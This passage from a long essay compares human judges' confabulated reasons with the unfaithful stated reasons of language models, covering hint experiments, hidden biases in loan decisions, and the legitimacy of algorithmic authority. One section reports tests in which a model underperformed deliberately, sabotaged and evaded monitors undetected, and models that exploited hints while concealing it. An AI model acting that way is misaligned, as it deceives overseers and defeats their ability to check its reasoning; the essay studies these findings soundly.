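Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. Researchers have since given the same appeal to language models. The defendant was a general who had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that the group was attacking civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not directed his help specifically at those crimes, so the only question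 was whether a conviction legally required that he had.

The researchers randomly varied two things, one of which was the precedent each judge received. Some judges received a decision that required "specific direction", which favoured the general, and others received one that rejected this requirement. Both precedents were weak enough that a judge could find grounds to set them aside.

The study also varied who the general was. Its *Online Appendix* reproduces the materials that the judges read. In one version he was Ante Horvat, a Croat who later helped to lead a reconciliation commission and whose lawyers spoke of his deep regret at the bloodshed. In the other he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired a party called United Serbia and had told the trial court that he only regretted that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Both men had given the same kinds of help with the same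 knowledge. Remorse is irrelevant to whether someone aided and abetted a crime, though it might affect the length of the sentence.

Law professors surveyed about the experiment expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges upheld Vuković's conviction in 13 of 15 cases but Horvat's in only 7 of 17. According to Spamann and Klöhn, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments if the defendant made no difference. The precedent had no detectable effect. Judges whose precedent favoured the defendant upheld his conviction in 9 of 14 cases, and those whose precedent went against him did so in 11 of 18, a slightly lower rate.

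The judges' written reasons give a very different impression. Twenty of the 32 discussed the precedent, and half of those followed it. One who cleared Horvat wrote that the precedent settled the question in his favour. One who upheld Vuković's conviction dismissed the relevant passage of the same precedent as dicta, a side remark that is not binding. Either explanation would pass as ordinary legal reasoning. No judge cited the general's nationality or character as a reason for the decision, although one who upheld Horvat's conviction mentioned in passing "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

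Three judges gave no real reasons for their votes, and three others seem to have entered the wrong vote, since their reasons support the opposite result. Correcting those three votes gives 14 out of 15 for Vuković and 9 out of 17 for Horvat, which narrows the gap from about 45 percentage points to about 40. The two versions also differed in nationality, remorse and politics at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these influenced the judges.

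It also cannot show that any particular judge confabulated. Many would no doubt have upheld either man's conviction, and some may have noticed their dislike of Vuković and kept it out of their opinions. The defendant's effect on the decisions appears only when someone compares the two groups, and a defendant who has only one opinion cannot do that. The applicant from district D, who had only one letter, had the same problem.

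Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including the American judges. Outside the United States, they added a much stronger precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision on exactly the same facts. The precedent's effect was still barely detectable, and they estimated it to be smaller than the effect of the defendant's attributes. It was also smaller than the effect of the arbitrary example (10, 25 or 40 years) that the researchers gave when they asked the judges to set a prison term. Spamann and colleagues consider written opinions poor evidence of how judges think, because judges have to project a certain image to keep their legitimacy.

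The sympathy effect did not appear in every experiment. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected the outcome, perhaps because a car accident stirs less feeling than a massacre. They also found at best weak evidence that the law affected the outcome, a result that is more consistent across the experiments than the sympathy effect. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024), 91 students from elite American law schools decided the war crimes appeal largely by the precedent and not by sympathy, the reverse of what 31 federal judges had done.

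The war crimes appeal depended on a question that the law left open, and sympathy probably influences judges less where a statute gives a clear answer. But judges have a lot of discretion in sentencing. Judge Horne may have been sincere but wrong when he said that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the COMPAS score.

### The double-standard argument

If people can't reliably say why they decided as they did, it may seem unfair to insist that software should. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions face an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people have an unrealistically high opinion of how transparent humans can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument in three steps:

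1. An opaque AI system is no harder to see into than a person making the same decision.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, the worry is a mistake.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Zerilli and his colleagues are a little more cautious, writing that AI fares "little worse or better" than people and that at least some proposals for regulation could set the bar too high. They still want AI to provide explanations, but of the kind that people give each other. For this they borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by attributing beliefs and aims. A lender's software would cite the missed payment, and nobody would have to describe what they call the "architectural innards" of the model.

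### Whether AI is as transparent as people

The evidence on confabulation shows that people are often wrong about their own reasons, but this is not enough to establish the first premise. Peters notes that Zerilli and his colleagues move from saying that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives to denying that human decisions are more transparent than algorithmic ones. Even if judges often confabulate, some of their decisions may still be easier to understand than a model's.

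Peters also thinks that the comparison overlooks how giving a reason affects the person who gives it. Suppose a recruiter tells a candidate that she rejected him for lack of experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will probably accuse her of inconsistency. She knows this, so she has a motive to act on that reason from then on. Even if lack of experience was not why she rejected the first candidate, it may well affect how she treats the next one. Philosophers call this mindshaping, because describing one's own mind in a certain way helps to make it that way.

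Follow-ups to the photograph experiment offer some support. When researchers showed people the same faces again, those fooled by the switch tended to choose the face they had defended over the one they had first preferred. In a similar study, researchers tricked people into taking the opposite of their own view on a political question. Many still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

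Software that explains an opaque model usually has no influence over the model. One widely used method, LIME, makes small changes to the inputs, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula describes the model's behaviour around one case, but the model does not use it. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity but is explained as using age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the data. The explanation will often predict the output correctly, but it is false and will stay false until a programmer notices. A judge who gave age as her reason could at least start deciding by age.

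Peters makes a similar point about intuition. A doctor who can no longer say why she is sure of a diagnosis may have once learned the reasons and practised until she stopped needing them. Her intuition is opaque, but it began with reasons that other doctors had examined, whereas a machine-learning model finds patterns in data without anyone weighing reasons for them. Peters admits that people absorb stereotypes the same way they absorb good habits.

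This is a real difference between people and the explanation software that Peters describes, but it helps the next defendant more than the one in front of the judge because, as Peters accepts, giving a reason cannot alter what caused a decision already made. The experiments also show people committing themselves to a preference that someone else had planted. Peters takes how seldom people accuse each other of inconsistency as a sign that they mostly live up to their stated reasons, but people can't object to an inconsistency they haven't noticed. In the war crimes experiment, each judge decided a single case, so no reader of one opinion could have seen any inconsistency.

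Zerilli defends the comparison in his later work on explaining machine learning. He proposes that explanations of a model should predict its outputs at least as well as human decision-makers' explanations predict their own decisions. He sees no reason to think machine-learning systems would do worse, since they have no motive to deceive and are still much simpler than brains. Peters replies that people learn to live up to their reasons precisely because other minds are complicated and sometimes deceptive. He knew of no study comparing the accuracy of the two kinds of explanation, so neither side had the evidence to settle the question.

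In one respect, software is easier to understand than any judge, because anyone with access to a formula or a risk score can run the same case twice with one fact changed. Spamann and Klöhn couldn't test the same judge on both Horvat's appeal and Vuković's, because the judge would remember the first. They had to recruit 32 judges and compare averages, so they don't know which judges the defendant influenced. Changing one fact doesn't explain how a model works, but it can reveal a factor that a written explanation leaves out. This test requires access, though, and Northpointe would not even tell Loomis how it weighed his answers.

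So the first premise is true of only some comparisons. If Northpointe had published COMPAS's weights, Loomis would have understood it better than he understood Judge Horne. But a judge who explains a sentence is probably easier to understand than an inscrutable model with an unreliable explanation.

### Whether equal transparency would be enough

Hill disputes the second premise, and his objection would hold even if people and AI were equally transparent. It concerns the hidden processes in each. He argues that in people these processes are stable, similar from one person to the next, and relatively safe, whereas opaque AI changes quickly and developers build it from very different data and for different goals.

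His most extreme example is the fear, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips because it found a strange way of following its instructions. Nobody can fully explain how a human brain works either, but no hidden process in it would lead a person to do that. An AI might also give plausible reasons for each of its decisions, which would only hide the danger.

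Hill's other example is discrimination. Zerilli and his colleagues answer complaints about biased software by pointing out that people are biased too. They suggest compulsory upgrades and maintenance for software, like the refresher courses professionals have to take. Hill thinks this is a good answer if software only repeats familiar prejudices. He worries that AI will "take our racism and run with it", finding new ways to discriminate and new ways to hide them. The browser rule shows how this might happen, since nobody would think to check whether a lender was penalising an ethnic group through its choice of web browser.

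Hill denies that this is prejudice in favour of humans. If new kinds of people appeared who changed as fast as AI and might care as little about human concerns, he would not trust them with decisions either.

Hill's objection applies much better to a model with thousands of inputs than to the simple risk tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in most courts, which rarely surprise anyone allowed to inspect them. He also makes human opacity sound more predictable than it is. Law professors, who study judges for a living, guessed wrong about what would sway judges in the war crimes appeal. Still, favouring a remorseful man over a hateful one is a recognisable human failing, and courts have some idea of how to guard against it.

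Reasons can also be the wrong kind of explanation when something has broken. If a self-driving car swerves because of a faulty sensor, investigators need to know about the sensor, not that the car "believed" there was an obstacle. Similarly, a loan applicant whose details a clerk mistyped needs to know about the typing error. Asking for technical detail in these cases does not hold machines to a special standard, because people do the same with each other. When a driver swerves during a seizure, people look for a medical explanation rather than the driver's reasons.

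People, unlike software, also have a right to privacy. It would be wrong for a court to make a judge take tests of his private sympathies before every sentencing. A company may have a commercial interest in keeping its software secret, but that seems a much weaker reason than a judge's privacy for withholding information from a defendant.

Lazar responds to the whole comparison with human minds by arguing that institutions can explain their procedures without knowing what anyone was thinking. A court, for example, can say what evidence it heard, which law it applied and where the defendant can appeal. In Peters's summary, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure similarly argues that legal norms and checks by other people may make up for the weaknesses of individual minds.

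The war crimes experiment partly tests this hope, and the result is not encouraging. The judges had briefs from both sides, a statement of agreed facts and a duty to give reasons, but who the defendant was still made a large difference. The test is only partial because the judges worked alone, with no colleagues to argue with and no higher court to correct them. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, note that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any. They add that several studies have examined whether giving reasons makes judges less prone to bias.

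Defenders of the double-standard argument can fairly respond that software also works inside institutions. A benefits agency can publish its procedure, hear appeals and audit its model. These safeguards make the model's opacity matter less, as they do for a judge's, but only if the agency really has them. An appeal does little good if the official who hears it just runs the same model again, whereas a higher court at least brings different judges to the case.

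### One error in many places

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman add the problem of scale in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer or lender may not seriously wrong anyone, but that it becomes serious when many institutions use the same system and all reject the same people. An applicant from district D can try another lender if each has its own odd rules, but will score 610 everywhere if they all buy the same formula.

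Inconsistency among human judges can keep one error from affecting every defendant. Ten of the 17 judges who decided Horvat's appeal cleared him and seven did not, so the outcome depended partly on which judges heard the case. That is unfair, but another man in his position would have had another chance with different judges. A single model that misapplied the law would make the same error for every such defendant.

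A defender of algorithms could answer that an error repeated thousands of times is easier to spot than thousands of different ones, and that engineers can correct it everywhere at once. People can share errors too. In the seven-country experiment, sympathy for the defendant influenced judges, and a software update cannot correct that. These are good points, but they only hold if somebody is looking for the error and has the power and the will to correct it. The makers of COMPAS could have changed every score in Wisconsin at once, but nobody had yet validated the tool on people there.

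The scale at which software is used is also a reason to ask more of it than of judges, whether or not judges are transparent. One thorough investigation of a widely used model can protect everyone the model assesses, so the cost per person is small. Investigating every judge as thoroughly would cost far more, and each investigation would protect only the people in one courtroom.

### How much of the argument survives

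The double-standard argument succeeds only in showing that it is unreasonable to reject a system just because nobody can fully explain what caused its output, since no judge or loan officer can do that for their own decisions either. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that insisting on a full explanation could do harm where an inscrutable system is more accurate than the people it would replace. The argument does not settle whether people are owed another person's attention when a decision is made about them, however accurate the system is.

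The argument is compatible with placing special demands on AI. It can be reasonable to require a lender to test its model for hidden factors, trace technical faults and open its records to the applicants it refuses, even if it asks less of its loan officers. The reasons are that one model can affect many people, experts can test it more easily, and its mistakes may be unfamiliar.

A shared standard doesn't have to be a low one. The evidence about judges is just as good a reason to ask more of people as to ask less of algorithms. Courts could compare a judge's decisions across similar defendants, much as auditors compare a model's outputs. They could then check Judge Horne's assurance that the COMPAS score made no difference by looking at the sentences he gave to people with similar records and lower scores.

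## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its reasons

COMPAS gave Judge Horne three scores, and he wrote the reasons for the sentence himself. A language model could write the reasons too. Paar (2026) writes in *Justice Not Found* that such a model "sounds like a judge" because it sets out the facts, summarises the evidence, states the law and offers an opinion. A bare score prompts a defendant to ask where it came from, whereas a written opinion already appears to include that explanation.

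In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner said of the arguments language models produce that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He also cited surveys suggesting that most federal judges now use AI tools in some capacity.

### Faithful, plausible and sound

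Faithfulness is the degree to which a system's stated reasons match what produced its output. Reasons are plausible if a reader finds them convincing, and legally sound if their facts are right and the law supports the decision on those grounds.

Suppose a lender uses a language model to review loan files, and the model refuses an applicant because she writes informally. The refusal letter gives her debts as the reason, and they are too high under the lender's rules. The letter is plausible and sound, but unfaithful. A letter that gave her writing style as the reason would have been faithful but unsound. A stated reason is faithful if it matches the model's nearest equivalent to a motivating reason, and sound if it is a justifying reason for the decision.

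A language model writes text in small pieces, each influenced by everything it has already written. Its stated reasons can therefore help produce its verdict only if it writes them first. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, write a long chain of thought before they answer. But writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they led to the verdict, since something else in the file may already have biased the chain of thought towards one result.

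### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by changing something that should not affect its answer, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention the change. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues did this by adding an answer that a supposed expert favoured, or by putting the correct answer in the same position in every worked example. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned these influences. Shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study had similarly chosen stockings by position but given other reasons for their choice.

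Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran a larger test on reasoning models in 2025. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model's chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Models rewarded in training for exploiting the hints learned to use them more, but mentioned using them less than 2 per cent of the time.

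Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, whose account of the Anthropic study supplies these figures, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each hint, which always pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that answer. The faithfulness rate is then

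faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table leaves out a sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
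| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 for the worst model to 89.9 for the best. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost double its result in the Anthropic study. Young offers three possible explanations: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge may have accepted looser acknowledgements.

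The measured faithfulness rate depends heavily on the method of marking. A second method, which started by searching for telltale words, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For the professor hint, the word search credited any mention of the professor and gave 97.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view, gave 53.9 per cent. A judge can similarly mention a defendant's remorse without admitting that it affected the decision. Any faithfulness figure therefore needs a description of what counted as an admission.

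Most people who receive a decision will see only the final answer, so they will not learn about a hint that appears only in the working. Young searched workings and answers for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the workings but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, referred to the hint in 93 per cent of its workings and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 influenced answers in a similar way. The hint appeared in the working but not the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may reflect brevity, because his prompts asked for exactly one answer to each question and a short reply leaves most things out.

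### Hidden factors in loan decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that ordinary files might contain, unlike a note about a Stanford professor. The researchers had seven language models decide loan applications, choose job candidates to interview and admit students to university. Another model read a few files and suggested details that might sway a decision, such as religion or writing style. The researchers then made two versions of each file that differed, as far as possible, only in one of these details.

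If the detail makes no difference, the pairs in which only version A succeeds should be about as common as the pairs in which only version B does. The size of the effect is

Δ = (pairs where only A succeeds − pairs where only B succeeds) ÷ all pairs

The researchers looked for imbalances too large to put down to chance, after correcting for the number of details they tested. They called a detail an unverbalised bias if the models' reasoning cited it as a reason for the decision in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision flipped.

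Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a single sentence about the applicant's religion. In explaining the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In explaining the approval, it treated the same ratio as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 such pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 loans. Where the two decisions in a pair differed, it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of its responses.

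Two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. The detected gender effects favoured women and the detected race effects favoured minorities, though the researchers warn that other features of the files could have influenced the direction. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. A lender might defend a preference for formal writing, but would first need to know that the model has one.

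To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain details and hide this in its reasoning. The method caught 85 per cent of these planted biases. But it can find only biases that a person or a model has proposed for testing, and it mistakes some passing mentions for reasons. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and then described it as irrelevant to the loan, which led the method to wrongly drop some factors.

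### Inside the working

The hint test also misses any influence that leaves the answer unchanged. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important the steps in a model's reasoning look with how much they affect the answer. In one set of 100 examples, a cue suggested a particular answer. The model switched to that answer in 58 examples, had already chosen it in 37 and did not choose it in five. Adding the cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer, even when the model would have given the same answer without it. A hint test would record no influence in those 37 examples, although the answer apparently depended more on the cue and less on the reasoning than before.

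Interpretability researchers try to find the mechanism inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method works, but it is not the one the researchers found. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to do it some other way.

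Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved than Sol overall and saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

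OpenAI asked whether someone reading the chain of thought can catch misconduct. Whether the chain of thought gives the true grounds of an ordinary decision is a different question, because a model could be honest about its misconduct and still leave out the effect of an applicant's writing style. Even so, a court that hoped to rely on the chain of thought should note OpenAI's conclusion that auditors need methods beyond reading it.

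### GPT-4o decides the war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges and, as they had, varied the precedent and how sympathetic the general seemed. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. American law students had responded in much the same way, while the judges had done the opposite.

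The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. Neither worked. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the authors lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

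Judged by the hint test, GPT-4o's reasons look more faithful than the judges'. It wrote that the general's character was irrelevant, and changing his character made no difference to its decisions. The judges never gave his character as a reason, though it had swayed them as a group, and they often discussed a precedent that had made no detectable difference. But the experiment varied only the general's character and the precedent, which were chosen to test a theory about judges, so it did not show whether GPT-4o would have decided differently if one side's brief had been longer or more formal.

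Posner said in his lecture that the pattern held in further experiments. In a problem about which jurisdiction's law applied, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got facts or law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. He suggested that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, but not what actually influenced the judges who wrote them.

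But language models are not formalists in every role. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors with assigned profiles in controversial criminal cases. Early impressions persisted, and the jurors' politics or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. An emotional statement from the defendant could help or hurt the defendant. The profiles presumably caused some of this, since a model playing a juror with strong views was told to have them. Still, the result counts against the claim in Posner and Saran's summary that formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture".

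Posner and Saran do not think GPT-4o's formalism makes it a better judge. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote in *Cyber-U*, they argue that human judges can depart from rules when following them would produce bad results. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students must also conclude that professionals judge better than GPT-4o.

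Experience may well teach judges when to bend a rule, but the war crimes appeal is a poor example because the general's remorse was irrelevant to the question before them. No judge gave the remorse as a reason, so nobody could argue with the judges about whether it was a good one.

### Machine and human rationalisation

The hint that falsely reports a model's answer from an earlier conversation closely resembles the experiment in which researchers secretly switched people's photographs. In both, the subject is presented with a choice they never made as if it were their own, and gives reasons for it. Most people did not notice the switched photograph, while the hint changed a model's answer only about one time in nine. When it did, the model's reasoning usually did not acknowledge the hint.

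The cause may be similar too. Like the shoppers explaining their choice of stockings, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a plausible account of how it added the numbers, describing the method a person would be expected to use.

People who confabulate are sincere, but it is hard to say what sincerity would mean for a language model. When a model mentions a hint in its working but not in its answer, the omission looks more like a judge choosing what to disclose than a judge deceiving herself. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, told Rapoport that when the law forces a result she dislikes, she will probably rule from the bench instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote about her reluctance. She knows what she thinks and chooses how much of it to write down, but a difference between a model's working and its answer does not show that the model makes this choice.

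Peters's argument that people grow into their stated reasons also applies differently to language models. A chain of thought can influence the verdict that follows it, so it can have more effect on the decision than the outside explanations he criticises. But a judge who says she refused probation because of a defendant's record remembers saying it, and her colleagues may hold her to it. A language model normally starts the next case with no memory of the last one, unless someone includes the earlier decision in its prompt.

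Changing the general moved the judges' decisions by 40 percentage points or more, while the hidden factors in the loan, hiring and admissions tests typically moved a model's decisions by two to six points. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the evidence does not support the idea that people's reasons are faithful and machines' reasons are not.

### Whether a sound opinion is good enough

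An appeal court mostly works from the record and the judge's written reasons, and does not investigate what went on in her mind. If the facts are right, the law is correctly stated and the result follows, the losing party usually has little to complain about. A language model's opinion could arguably be judged the same way. Lawyers can check its citations and logic, and later litigants can rely on its statement of the law, whatever happened inside the model. An opinion that does not reflect how the model reached its result could even be better than one that does, if the model reached the right result by a strange route and then found the proper grounds for it.

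This works well when the law allows only one answer. If a debtor plainly owes a sum and has no defence, an order to pay is correct, and a hidden preference for formal writing has not harmed the debtor.

Reviewing the stated reasons for a decision works badly when a competent lawyer could write a sound opinion for either side, as in the war crimes appeal and the loan application where the same debt could look disqualifying or manageable. An appeal court could approve either loan letter, because each would rest on a real fact about the applicant's finances. The applicant's religion decided which letter was written, and a court could not discover this by reviewing one letter alone. Cases that reach an appeal are more likely than most to be close, so this kind of review is weakest in the cases where people most need it.

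Correcting an unfaithful opinion is also difficult. If a higher court rejects a judge's stated ground and returns the case, she can drop that ground and reconsider, but a model whose stated ground had no effect on its decision can supply another and reach the same result. The Wisconsin court's limits on COMPAS have a similar problem. They forbid judges to let the score decide a sentence, but a well-written opinion cannot prove that the score didn't decide it.

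Human judges are not a safe alternative, since the same objections apply when a judge confabulates an opinion. When the arguments are evenly balanced, Posner would still prefer a person: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His preference about who should decide is reasonable, but a person's reasons for the result may be no more faithful than a model's.

A court could have a model decide the same case again, which it could not do with a judge. Whoever runs the system could resubmit the file with the parties' names exchanged, the religion removed or the informal letter rewritten, enough times to separate a real effect from random variation. If the result kept changing with these details, the losing party would have a ground for complaint that they could not have found by reading the opinion. If the result stayed the same, that would be reassuring only about the details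 that had been changed.

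## Whether authority must be intelligible to be legitimate

When software helps to decide a case, the person who loses has an interest in knowing how the decision was made. Lazar argues that the rest of the community does too, because officials act in the community's name, and its members cannot tell whether those officials are acting within their rights if nobody can explain what happened. If he is right, the secrecy of COMPAS wronged the people of Wisconsin as well as Eric Loomis.

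### The argument from publicity

Lazar's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments and companies use automated decision systems to govern people.
2. Those who govern must have procedural legitimacy and authority.
3. They have neither unless a reasonably competent member of the community can find out that they have both.
4. Nobody can find this out without an explanation of how the system reaches decisions and who is responsible for them.
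5. Therefore, whoever governs through an automated decision system must be able to explain it to the community.

Lazar uses "govern" to mean settling, carrying out and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. A benefits agency governs in this sense, as does a social media company when it decides which posts to remove. The second premise comes from a suspicion of power itself. People with power over others can wrongly interfere in their lives, stand above them in a hierarchy, and take decisions out of their joint control. Lazar accepts that a good enough purpose can outweigh these objections, but the objections go away only if the powerful keep to known limits and have the community's authorisation.

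Most of the dispute is about the third premise, the publicity requirement. Part of the case for it is practical, since citizens can't challenge or replace an official for breaking the rules if they can't tell that the official broke them. Lazar also argues that equality depends on how people understand their relations with each other, so people who can't tell whether others treat them as equals don't really enjoy equality. This seems too strong, because a landlord who treats all his tenants alike has treated them equally even if they can't know it. But the practical argument is enough to support the premise as far as legitimacy is concerned.

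Lazar compares authorisation to consent. A neighbour who sees a stranger driving off in a car whose owner is abroad has reason to stop the stranger, even if the owner agreed to lend it. The owner needs to tell the neighbour, or at least give the borrower the keys.

Lazar's main example is a town that decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies each one privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she did not drop. If the constable had real authority, the order would give her a reason to obey and bystanders a reason not to interfere. But he can't prove that the town appointed him, and an impostor would look and sound the same. Lazar concludes that the town tried to create authority and failed.

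An undercover police officer has authority before showing anyone a badge, but the police have a record of the officer's appointment that a court can check later. Nobody could ever check the constable's appointment. The difference between the two cases shows that people must be able to find out who has authority, even if they don't know yet, and the third premise requires only that. An engineer who chooses the weights in a risk score is in much the same position as the constable if no record shows who asked for those weights or approved them.

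### What citizens need to know

Lazar argues that citizens have to make some effort, but need to understand only enough to judge whether those in power are using that power legitimately and with authority. He does not ask governments to explain the inner workings of a model to everyone.

They need to know which rules the system applies and whether anyone changed those rules to make them easier to program. They also need to know what evidence it uses, including the data used to train a model. Criminal courts exclude some evidence even when it bears on the defendant's guilt, and Lazar would similarly keep people's browsing history out of credit decisions.

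An explanation should also show whether a decision was robust, meaning that it would have stayed the same after a small change in the data or the model's design. Suppose the lender that penalised residents of district D had two formulas that predicted defaults equally well overall. One gives the applicant 610 points and the other gives 630, and the cut-off is 620. The refusal then depends on which formula an engineer happened to pick, and the applicant could not learn this from the chosen formula, even if the lender published it in full.

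Citizens must also be able to trace each decision through the people who shaped it, back to someone the community authorised. Lazar gives online copyright as an example where they cannot. Governments have left much of the enforcement to digital platforms, which avoid liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly. The platforms therefore remove more than the law requires, in effect changing copyright law without authorisation.

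The *Loomis* case met these demands only in part.

| What citizens need to know | What people could find out in *Loomis* |
|---|---|
| Rules | The court set public limits on how judges may use a score, but Northpointe kept the weights secret |
| Evidence | The report listed Loomis's answers, but his expert said the sentencing court did not know whom COMPAS compared him with |
| Robustness | Loomis could not test whether one different answer would have changed his scores |
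| Responsibility | Judge Horne chose the sentence, but only he could say how much the scores had influenced him |
| Authority | Horne had authority to pass sentence, while a private company decided how to turn answers into scores |

Lazar thinks that institutions could give explanations like these with existing technology, without having to explain how an inscrutable model works. But he also wants decisions to rest on the right reasons. For example, software that predicts whether something bad will happen to a person should not settle whether it would be that person's fault. Confirming that a model with thousands of inputs meets this standard seems to require some explanation of the model itself. Lazar asks only that developers identify what each input contributes "where possible", and he says that legitimacy comes in degrees. An agency that uses an inscrutable model can therefore have some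 legitimacy, but less than one that can show what its decisions depend on.

### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher comes to a similar worry by supposing that algorithms do make better decisions. He calls a system of government an algocracy if algorithms structure and limit how people take part in it, much as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. Algorithms can do this just by collecting and organising the information on which officials act, without any machine seizing power.

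Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Its premises are that some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure leads to them, that producing these better outcomes makes a procedure legitimate, and that some people are better than others at recognising them. It seems to follow that those people should have most or all of the power. Estlund presents this as a threat to democracy, and Danaher points out that the same reasoning applies if algorithms replace the experts. The more accurate the software becomes, the stronger the case for leaving decisions to it, even if fewer people can understand those decisions or take part in them.

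Keeping a human in the process may not help much. A tax officer might have to approve every audit that the software proposes, but if the software relies on patterns too complex to put into words, she has no good basis for overruling it. Danaher distinguishes this problem from the more familiar complaint that governments collect people's data in secret. Disclosing everything the agency had collected would answer that complaint, but the officer would still not understand the recommendation.

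Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends both on good results and on how a procedure treats people. He doubts that either resisting algocracy or accommodating it will work without endangering other things people value about public decisions. Lazar is more hopeful because he thinks citizens can judge a system without understanding its model. At the tax office, citizens might know who bought the software, what data it uses and who approves its proposals, even though nobody understands why it picked a particular taxpayer. That is tolerable for an audit, because an auditor will go through the accounts before the taxpayer owes anything, but much harder to accept for a prison sentence.

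### Public reason

Knowing how a system works does not settle whether it is acceptable. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank that tells a rejected applicant that its model has predicted the outcomes of past loans well. The applicant may doubt that machine learning is a sound way to judge her. If the bank's standards always decide such disputes, accountability becomes a formality, but letting the applicant's standards decide would allow anyone with unusual standards to reject even a careful and accurate system.

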